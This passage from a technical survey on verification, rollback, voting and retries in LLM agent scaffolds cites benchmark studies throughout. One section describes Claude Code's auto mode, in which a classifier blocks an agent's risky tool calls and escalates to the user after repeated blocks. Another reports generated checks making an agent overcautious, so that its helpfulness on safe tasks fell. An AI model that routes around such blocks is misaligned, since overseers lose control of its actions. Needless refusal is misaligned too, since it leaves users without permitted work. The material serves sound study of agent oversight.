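When tasks vary in difficulty, answers accepted after more retries are less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the later tries went to hard tasks, where the first answer to pass the check was more likely to be wrong. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), the tests available during the run accepted 69 solutions from one small model and 62 from another. The final tests rejected 25 and 11 of these, respectively, which meant that retries had ended on tasks the models had not solved.

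Checking each attempt several times can greatly reduce the number of wrong steps accepted if the checker's errors are independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a scaffold that accepts a step only if it passes several checks. Suppose 10% of proposed steps are wrong, and a check passes 20% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. With one check, 2.3% of accepted steps are wrong, and 31% of 50-step runs are free of errors. With three checks, 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong, and 95% of such runs are free of errors. The extra rejections raise the average number of attempts per step only from 1.14 to 1.29.

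Repeating a check and taking a majority vote can make accepted answers less reliable if some wrong answers usually pass. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of attempts are right. The checker always accepts nine tenths of the right answers and always rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass each check with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.05. After a single check, 56% of accepted answers are right. A majority vote over many checks lowers this to 50%, because the wrong answers that usually pass a single check now pass almost every time. Requiring answers to pass three checks out of three would raise it to about 70% in this example, but no amount of rechecking would remove a wrong answer that the checker always accepts.

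### Going back

When later steps already depend on a mistake, an agent given only feedback may just patch the consequences. A rollback returns the run to an earlier point. It has to restore the files and other records the agent has changed as well as the text in its context. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback itself if it gives a concrete reason. It returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, because otherwise it could easily make the same choice again.

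Rollback requires a good step to go back to. Hegde estimated that at most 16% of Llama 2 7B's failures on word problems contained any correct work before the first error. For the rest, which had no false equation or went wrong at the first step, going back meant restarting a problem the model had just failed. Even a perfect detector would have gained only about five percentage points with the same number of retries. Stronger models probably make more isolated slips, but a developer can measure where an agent's errors occur before building a rollback system.

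The scaffold cannot undo some actions, so those actions have to pass their checks before it takes them. It can delete a draft itinerary, but it cannot unsend an email or recover the price of a non-refundable ticket.

### interwhen: correcting a single run

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that combines blocking, feedback, rollback and abstention. Each check returns a verdict of "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". In one τ²-bench retail task, for example, the refund for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment method. The verdict is "violated" if the agent tries to send the refund to another card, and "unknown" if the original payment method has not yet come up.

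One of the test tasks, Maze, asks multiple-choice questions about the route through a grid. The system handles it as follows:

1. The model reasons in its usual way. After every 40 blank lines, the system forks the run, which means that it starts a second copy of the model from the trace so far.
2. A prompt makes the copy list the moves traced up to that point in a fixed format, each with its starting square, direction and end square. The original model continues reasoning in the meantime.
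3. Code compares the listed moves with the maze and looks for walls, wrong positions and miscounted turns.
4. If the verdict is "satisfied" or "unknown", the original run continues undisturbed.
5. If it is "violated", the system stops the original run, deletes what the model has written since the fork, and adds a sentence in the model's own voice, such as "Wait, I made an error at Step 4", with the reason. The model continues from there.
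6. The system allows five corrections. If the run needs more, it returns "No solution".

The fork lets the model reason in any form, since only the copy has to use the format the code can read. It also saves time, because a run without violations has to wait for a check only before a tool call that changes something, such as a refund.

The rollback deletes only the text written after the system made the copy. The mistake was already in the trace by then, so the model has to correct it by responding to the feedback. It usually did so on Maze, where the first correction raised the average probability that the model gave to the right answer from 0.40 to 0.88. Later corrections added less, partly because the probability was already higher. Of the 281 runs that received a correction, only 78 needed a second and 24 a fifth.

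The copy of the trace can also be wrong or incomplete. This was rare on Maze, where 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong and 15 were missing. For tool calls, code reads the name and arguments directly, and a small model extracts any other values from the user's messages. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 values from messages. A missing value produces the verdict "unknown", which lets the run continue. That is sensible midway through a chain of reasoning, but a developer may prefer to stop on "unknown" before an irreversible payment.

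### Checks generated from a policy

In interwhen, a frontier model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) writes the checks in advance. It reads the policy document once, then writes code for each rule and a list of which checks apply to which tool calls. This cost about $2 for the telecom policy in τ²-bench.

A stricter version uses the proof assistant Lean. The model writes a formal specification of the rule, the code for the check, and a proof that the two always agree. For another wording of the refund rule, which also allows gift cards, these amount to:

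```
Specification: a refund is valid if and only if its target is the
               original payment method or a gift card
Check:         target == original or is_gift_card(target)
Theorem:       for every target and original, the check returns
               true if and only if the refund is valid
```

Lean accepts the check only if the proof succeeds. A person then only needs to compare the specification, which is shorter and easier to read than the code, with the sentence in the policy. The researchers did this for all 20 telecom rules and found no mismatches. The agent scored 83.8% on the telecom tasks with the Lean-verified checks and 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated. The proof does not show that the policy is complete or that the values given to the check are correct.

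### Three sources of checks, three claims

The main results come from 114 telecom tasks in which the agent has to fix a customer's phone or data plan. The model is Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. The tasks have two versions, one where the agent receives all the customer's information at the start and one where it has to work with a simulated customer in conversation.

| Checks | Score, information given at the start | Score, in conversation |
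|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| From the policy | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| From the policy and observed failures | 71.1% | not reported |
| From the policy, observed failures and the request | 87.7% | 55.3% |

Only the first ten points of the rise from 32.2% to 87.7% came from the policy alone. Those ten points are the best guide to what a developer who has only a rulebook could gain.

To gain the next 29 points, the researchers ran the model on ten training tasks and read the traces, looking for rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy omitted or stated differently. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. They corrected the policy and generated the checks again. The test tasks were separate, so the gain did not come from memorizing answers. But it supports a different claim, that a few failures with known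 right answers can reveal what a policy omits. A company using this method would need someone to decide what the right answer was for each failure.

The last 17 points came from a completeness check. A small model reads the customer's request and lists the tool calls it should lead to, and the scaffold does not let the agent finish until it has made them. This is more like giving the agent a to-do list than enforcing a rule, and it depends on how the small model interprets the request, which is easier to do when all the information is available at the start. Used alone, the check raised the score to only 38.7%, so it worked much better once the other checks had prevented most of the wrong actions.

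The same checks, unchanged, also helped other models. With the information given at the start, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. In conversation, both ended at about 59%.

The gains were much smaller on VitaBench, where agents book travel to suit a user's preferences. GPT-5.4 improved from 55.0% to 57.7%, GPT-5.4 Mini from 23.5% to 27.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 17.0% to 23.0%. A strong model probably makes fewer of the errors that such checks can catch, but the weaker models also gained little. Since VitaBench also supplies no policy, the main difficulty may be turning preferences into checks. The flight-booking agent's task resembles VitaBench more than it resembles the telecom tasks.

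Vague policies caused a different problem by making the generated checks too cautious. AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, lists failures to avoid, such as "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information", but doesn't specify which information is necessary. With checks generated from the policy and the request, Qwen3-30B's safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3%, but its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%. It also used 32% more tokens.

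### Checking the process or only the answer

A simpler system waits for the final answer, checks it, and starts again if the answer fails. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues compared this with interwhen, using the same checks and at most four attempts. On Maze, checking the process gave 97.9% and checking only the answer gave 88.8%. On a test of writing Lean code, the scores were 76.5% and 64.0%.

In Maze, the answer-only check must have rejected almost nothing, since that version used no more tokens than an unchecked run, which scored 88.5%. The answer is a letter from A to D, which gives code much less to test than a list of moves. In the Game of 24, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, the final expression contains everything the check needs, and both versions reached 99.5%. Process checks still used fewer tokens there, 69% of an ordinary run's compared with 106% for answer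 checks, because they could stop the model as soon as it had found a valid expression.

These puzzles show how well feedback steers a model, but they overstate the practical benefit, because code that can check every move in a maze could easily solve the maze. The telecom tasks are better evidence of that benefit, since no short program could do the agent's whole job.

### When correction helps in the long run

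Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues also give a mathematical model of when feedback helps. At each step, a run is in one of two states, compliant or in violation. Without checks, a compliant run falls into violation with probability *δ* at the next step, and a run in violation recovers by itself with probability *γ*. In the long run, it is compliant for a share of steps equal to

*γ* / (*γ* + *δ*)

With an error rate of 0.02 and a self-recovery rate of 0.05, this is 0.05 / 0.07, or 71%.

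A checker adds four more probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that it detects a violation and *k* the chance that it accepts a compliant step. Let *r* be the chance that feedback repairs a real violation, and *s* the chance that a compliant run stays compliant after feedback it did not need. A compliant run now stays compliant with probability

*a* = *k*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *k*)*s*

and a run in violation becomes compliant with probability

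*b* = *dr* + (1 − *d*)*γ*

The long-run share of compliant steps is then *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*). Here are two invented checkers for the same agent:

| | Good checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, *d* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance of good steps, *k* | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| Repair, *r* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Safe feedback, *s* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| *a* | 0.978 | 0.866 |
| *b* | 0.725 | 0.175 |
| Long-run compliance | 97% | 57% |

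For the good checker, *a* = 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 and *b* = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05. For the poor one, *a* = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6 and *b* = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05. The poor checker is worse for the agent than having no checks. It interrupts 30% of good steps, and two in five of those interruptions cause a violation, so it creates far more violations than the agent would alone.

Compliance is as low as 71% only because the poor checker both rejects too many good steps and is worse at detecting and repairing violations. If it accepted 98% of good steps and otherwise stayed the same, compliance would be 86%. If it detected and repaired violations as well as the good checker but kept its false alarms, compliance would be 84%.

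The first theorem in the paper states the general condition. Checking does at least as well as not checking in the long run if and only if

*γ* / *δ* ≤ *b* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is 2.5 for this agent. The right side is about 34 with the good checker and 1.3 with the poor one. An agent that often recovers by itself needs a better checker, because the checker can add less. If the agent never recovers by itself, *γ* is zero and the condition always holds.

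The second theorem guarantees that checking never lowers compliance, in runs of any length, if three conditions hold: feedback repairs violations at least as often as the agent does alone, a compliant run is at least as likely to stay compliant as a run in violation is to recover, and false alarms either never happen or do no more harm than an ordinary step. The good checker fails the last condition, since *s* is 0.9 and an ordinary step is safe 98% of the time. After one step, compliance is 97.8% with the checker and 98% without it, but from the second step on, compliance is higher with the checker. If a checker raises many false alarms, its feedback could be worded as a suggestion that the model may reject, to limit the harm they do.

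The researchers measured these probabilities for two telecom rules. Without checks, agents broke the rules at a rate of 0.45 and never recovered. With checks, detection, acceptance and repair were all perfect, and compliance rose from 62% to 100%. The formula gives long-run compliance of 0% without checks and 69% with them, so it predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The real runs were short. The formula also treats violations as repairable in a later step, which is not true of a ticket the agent has already bought.

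### Branching with an unreliable checker

interwhen corrects one run. Other methods produce several and use the checker to choose between them. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compare the main ones. In a weighted vote, the model writes complete traces, and each answer's vote counts for more if the checker scores its trace highly. In beam search, the checker intervenes earlier. The scaffold extends several partial traces, keeps the extensions with the highest scores, and discards the rest.

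Their own method, VGSC, uses the scores less rigidly. The model proposes a next step. One scorer estimates *V*, the probability that the step is correct, and another estimates *Q*, the probability that a trace continuing from it will reach the right answer. The scaffold accepts the step with probability

(*V* × *Q*)^*α*

where *α* sets how much to trust the scorers. If *V* is 0.9 and *Q* is 0.8, the scaffold accepts the step 72% of the time when *α* is 1, but only 4% of the time when *α* is 10. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with high scores. It builds five traces this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

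The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and scorers based on a 7-billion-parameter one. The results are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 traces | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 traces | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
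| Beam search using *V* | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search using *Q*, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| VGSC, *α* = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search using *V* did worse than a single trace and used about 160 times the computation. One reason is that a step can be correct without making progress towards the answer. In one olympiad problem about a sequence of numbers, beam search kept choosing steps that calculated the next two terms. Each step scored 1.000, and the trace had reached the 21st term without any argument towards the answer. *Q* is meant to prevent this by favouring steps that make progress.

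Searching more widely can reduce accuracy. The scorers were trained on mathematics problems, and beam search using *V* remained competitive on a similar mathematics benchmark as its budget grew. On science questions, its accuracy began to fall once it kept three or more traces. The more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is that the highest score belongs to a mistake the scorer has overrated. VGSC's random acceptance makes it less sensitive to such errors, but not immune. One question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. But the scorer gave higher scores to traces that answered "no" on the grounds that the words are unrelated in meaning than to traces that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A plain vote gave the correct answer, while the weighted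 vote and VGSC did not.

VGSC uses more computation than its token counts suggest, since most of the computation goes into the scorers. It used about six times as much computation as the plain vote over 25 traces, for a gain of seven points. The generators in these experiments were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a scorer may help a strong reasoning model less.

Branching into several complete attempts and choosing among them helped little on interwhen's test tasks. On Maze, choosing the best of four traces with the same model as critic scored 88.6% and used four times the tokens of an ordinary run. interwhen scored 97.7% with 1.3 times the tokens, though its code checked mazes far more accurately than the critic did. Correcting one run is usually the better use of a precise check. Branching makes more sense when the checker can only compare attempts. The flight-booking agent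 could branch freely while it compares itineraries, but it has to settle on one before it pays.

### Handing over to a person

If the agent cannot satisfy a check, the scaffold can ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains how the company's coding agent does this. A classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent has to find another approach, and if the agent keeps trying blocked actions, Claude Code asks the user for permission. The guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* puts the threshold at three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When no user is present, repeated blocks end the run.

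Asking the user to approve every action instead works poorly because people often miss dangerous ones. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

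The company has an interest in the result, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Still, the gap is very large, which suggests that a person's approval offers little protection if the request looks like dozens before it. A request after repeated blocks is at least rarer, and the scaffold can show which condition failed. "This fare is non-refundable and your employer forbids that. Book it anyway?" gives the traveller more to consider than "Allow this action?", although the experiment did not compare wordings.

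### Abstaining

A limit on retries requires a decision about what to do when the agent reaches it. interwhen returns no answer. Forethought abandons only the failed task and continues with the others. Abstention is the right choice when the best available answer is too likely to be wrong for what is at stake. If a correct booking saves the traveller $20 worth of time and a wrong one costs $200, the agent should book only if the chance *p* that the booking is correct satisfies

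20*p* > 200(1 − *p*)

which means a chance above 91%. If the agent is only suggesting flights, a wrong suggestion might cost $2 of reading time, and the threshold falls to 9%.

Abstention makes the remaining answers look more accurate, so a fair comparison must also consider yield, which counts every abstention as a failure. An abstention can still be useful. If the agent reports that it found two flights on Friday, that both break the employer's rule on refunds, and that it has not paid for anything, the traveller can take over without starting again.

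## Preventing decline over long tasks and conversations

An agent can pass every check at the start of a task and still do badly by the end. Independent errors accumulate even if the error rate stays constant, as when the flight-booking agent misreads one fare in a hundred. Mistakes that stay in the context can also raise the error rate. The agent might copy a wrong date from its own notes, for example. And a model can lose track of instructions or facts as a conversation grows. By the twentieth message, the agent might forget that the traveller's employer forbids non-refundable tickets.

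| Cause of decline | How to recognize it | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | The error rate stays the same throughout | A check or a vote on every step |
| Earlier mistakes in the context | The error rate falls when someone corrects the earlier text | A check on each result before it enters the context, and on what stays there after a failure |
| Lost instructions or facts | The model does better when it gets everything in one message | A comparison of the current plan with a complete list of requirements |

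A developer can apply the tests in the middle column by editing a failed conversation and rerunning the model from that point. Decline over a long task often has more than one cause.

### Requirements spread over a conversation

Current models still do worse when a user reveals a task piece by piece. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured this with a test from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025). The test splits a benchmark question into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers then compare the model's score with its score when it gets the whole question at once.

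Spreading the information over a conversation lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete questions but did not have the smallest drop, so a model's ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it performs in a conversation.

Other tests also found losses, though not in every case. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persists when a model can look up documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the judge could not see tool results from earlier requests, which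 may explain part of the drop. *CAPITU* (2026) added writing instructions over three turns, and GPT-5-mini followed all of them in 96% of conversations, compared with 74% for Qwen3-14B.

The original experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. The models lost 39% of their single-message scores on average, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The newer models' smaller losses are not clear evidence of progress, because some of the difference must come from how the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o was tested in both studies and lost about 28 points out of 100 in 2025 but only 19 in 2026.

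Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, so the models could often still solve the task, but not dependably. They tended to propose a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even when the missing facts arrived. Splitting a question into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero still left a gap of about 30 points between the best and worst runs.

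Translation was an exception. The models translated a document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they had it all at once. New sentences do not change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Likewise, in a flight search, a late remark about baggage can change which flight is best.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They too argue that the models do not lack ability.

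### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Reasoning models can usually check a faulty solution, but seeing it may still lower their accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the results with one wrong solution on 21 of the harder problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

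| Model | Right with no earlier attempt | Right with one wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

The frontier models lost little or nothing on most of the competition sets, while most open models lost 10 to 20 points. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, a comparison of the arithmetic's structure showed that answers written after the wrong attempt resembled it more than answers written without it did. *Pigeonholing* (2026) adds that as mistakes accumulate in the context, open models become more susceptible and more confident, even in wrong answers.

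In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models without written reasoning were almost perfect when the history was fully correct, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong totals rose, and larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were as accurate when every earlier total was wrong as when every one was correct.

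The two results probably differ because the models had different material in their context. In the running-total task, the history contained bare numbers, and the reasoning models' traces did not refer back to them. Cheng and colleagues asked the model to study a complete argument. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model better from its own earlier results than from flawed reasoning steps that it has to read.

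Reasoning also lets a model carry out far more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers from the dictionary with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without written reasoning. They also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that repeated earlier mistakes contributed to roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

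### A million steps without an error

If errors come from independent slips and a crowded context, a scaffold can address both by giving each step to a fresh call and checking it before moving on. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks.

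Their system, MAKER, makes each move a separate task. A call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else from the run. It must return one move and the resulting position. With four disks, the first reply might look like this:

```
move = [1, 0, 1]
next_state = [[4, 3, 2], [1], []]
```

Disk 1 has moved from peg 0 to peg 1. The next call starts from this position, so a mistake in either line would spoil the rest of the run.

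To prevent that, the scaffold samples the same step several times and stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, three matching replies are enough. If one of the first three disagrees, the leading answer needs two more votes, for a count of four to one.

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

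*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

and the chance of completing all *s* steps is this number multiplied by itself *s* times. For the 20-disk puzzle, that gives:

| Replies that are right | No vote (*k* = 1) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | about 0% | about 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

Solving for *k* gives the lead needed to finish the whole task with probability *t*:

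*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*) / *p*), rounded up

With *p* = 0.999, *t* = 0.95 and *s* = 1,048,575, the top of the fraction is about −16.8 and the bottom about −6.9, which gives a ratio of 2.4 and a *k* of 3. For a task a thousand times longer, the top becomes −23.7 and the ratio 3.4, so *k* rises to 4. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation per step rises very slowly.

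The vote needs so few samples only because each task is so small. If each call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, most replies would contain an error, and the scaffold would need many more samples to find replies that agreed. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula in which the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER also rejects any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, because the model had often got caught in circular reasoning. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. When a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of rejecting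 them, both votes were wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

With *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took at least three million calls to the model. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

The method's main risk is a step that the model gets wrong more often than right, because extra votes then make the mistake more certain. At a step where only 40% of replies are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the vote succeeds 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and 8% with *k* = 6. One such step in a million is likely to ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the replies do not all make the same mistake, but their run did not need this.

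### Where step-level control carries over

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put a working strategy in every prompt, so each call only had to carry it out. They did this to study execution separately from planning, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They also describe an early version in which models propose ways to split up a task and vote on the proposals. It showed promise at multiplying large numbers, but that task also has a known procedure. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same one-move-per-call design, again on the Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle.

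Each position in the puzzle also has exactly one right move, so code can compare votes character by character. A choice of flight often has several good answers. If two flights are equally suitable and each vote is equally likely to go to either, a lead of three takes nine votes on average and is due only to chance. Voting would be more informative for the developer on narrower questions, such as whether a fare includes a bag.

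A compact state is the hardest condition to meet in other tasks. With 20 disks, the next call needs only their positions and the last move. The state of a trip includes what the traveller said about early mornings, which flights they have rejected and why, and what the employer allows. Someone has to decide which of these facts each call receives. If the scaffold leaves out the rule on refunds, every call will lack it, and they may all vote for a forbidden ticket. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. Splitting a task into fresh calls does better on long enough tasks if the accuracy lost to a growing context adds up to more than the loss from a handoff, and otherwise it never does better. A model that barely declines in a long context therefore has little to gain from splitting.

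Parts of many jobs do meet these conditions. When an agent extracts the price, baggage allowance and refund terms from 200 fare pages, the procedure is fixed, each field has one right value, and no page depends on another. Voting on each field would suit the extraction, but comparing the flights afterwards would need a different check.

### Restating the requirements

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding a model what the user had said. In one, the user repeated all earlier information in every message. In the other, the user added a final message that listed everything. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

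| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, repeating everything each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Piece by piece, then a final list | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The same list in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the conversation that came before the list. The old conversation lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 18 points and GPT-4o's by about 14, even though the latest message contained the complete requirements. So reminders help with lost facts but leave the model's premature answers in the context, while starting a new conversation with the full list removes both problems.

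Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have said, then take the summary to a new conversation. Their experiment used the exact pieces of the original question, so it did not test summaries written by a model, which might leave something out. A scaffold can avoid this risk by storing the traveller's confirmed requirements as separate entries and using code to copy them into the new prompt.

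### Clearing failed attempts

A scaffold that starts again has to decide what to keep. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations after replacing every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". Among tasks that are simply right or wrong, this rescued 50.9% of the failures and spoiled 14.7% of the successes. By the break-even rule used for critiques, clearing the replies pays if more than

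0.147 / (0.147 + 0.509) ≈ 22%

of conversations would otherwise fail. In this sample 31% did. The average hides large differences. Clearing helped all five models with tool calls but hurt four of them on code, perhaps because the deleted replies contained usable work. A developer should therefore measure the effect on each type of task before making it a rule.

Less drastic methods have had partial success. Cheng and colleagues had models write a strategy without referring to the wrong solution, then keep only its steps that fit the strategy. On hard science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, still below the 47.0% it scored with no earlier attempt. Since filtering at least doubles the computation, deleting the attempt is often better. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on long runs by keeping only the most recent turns. That works for a running total, which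 requires only the latest number, but it would eventually delete the employer's rule on refunds.

Small models benefit most from a fresh start. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), including a model's own failed program in the prompt lowered performance by 6.1 points, while including solutions to other tasks did not lower it. New attempts worked better than repairs for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with at most 1.7 billion parameters became more likely to repeat a failed tool call when the record of the failure stayed in the context.

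Clearing an agent's history becomes dangerous once the agent has changed something outside it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue in a weekly schedule. They edited the agent's history but left the wrong value in the plan, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points.

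| What the history contained | Next entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| The mistake, unedited | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| The mistake and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The mistake and a truthful note giving the right value | 66% |

The false record also contained the right value, yet it did more harm than leaving the mistake alone, possibly because the next model treated the entry as finished work. The study could not establish this. The truthful note helped by 15 points compared with the empty one, but writing it required the right value, which a checker often doesn't know.

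Deleting a failed calculation is reasonable because nothing outside the text depends on it. But if a flight-booking agent has reserved the wrong flight, the scaffold has to either cancel the reservation as well as delete the text, as a full rollback would, or keep a note that the reservation exists.

### Re-checking early commitments

Agents often finish without noticing an early mistake. Agents declared the task complete 1,074 times in the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their examples. In 393 of those cases, the plan still contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as entered. The confirmation showed only that the value had been entered, so a re-check has to compare it with the original requirement.

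Re-checking everything at every step has worked poorly. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new addition and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while re-checking.

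A commitment's position in the conversation is also a poor guide to whether it needs checking. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and blanked one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one such edit improved the result, though some of these improvements would have come from running the model again without any edit. How close the reply was to the end made almost no difference, so a rule such as "re-check the last five messages" would miss many of the replies that mattered.

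None of these studies tests a single re-check just before a consequential action. The closest evidence is the gain that interwhen's completeness check produced on the telecom tasks. Immediately before payment, such a re-check for the flight-booking agent would compare the date, airport and refund terms on the booking request with the traveller's stored requirements. Code can do this without reading the conversation, so the conversation's length doesn't affect the check.

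## Testing whether the protocol and its checks help

A good test separates the effect of a protocol and its checks from other causes of a higher success rate. Suppose the flight-booking agent succeeds on 80% of test requests, and on 83% after its developer adds an objection step and a set of checks. The new steps may have improved the agent's choices. But the agent also used more computing, which might have raised the success rate by itself. The developer may also have written the checks with the test requests in mind, or the second run may have scored higher by chance.

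### Five versions of the agent

| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plain | Handles the request in the model's usual way |
| Plain with voting | Runs the plain version several times, at the same total cost as the protocol with checks, and takes the most common answer |
| Filler | Writes irrelevant steps as long as the protocol's |
| Protocol | Carries out the protocol's steps without checks |
| Protocol with checks | Carries out the steps, runs the checks and responds when one fails |

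Safeguards that the agent needs in any case, such as the payment limit, stay in all five. Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Filler and plain | The effect of extra text alone |
| Protocol and filler | The effect of what the steps contain |
| Protocol with checks and protocol | The effect of the checks, including any retries they trigger |
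| Protocol with checks and plain with voting | Whether the whole scaffold is a better use of the same money |

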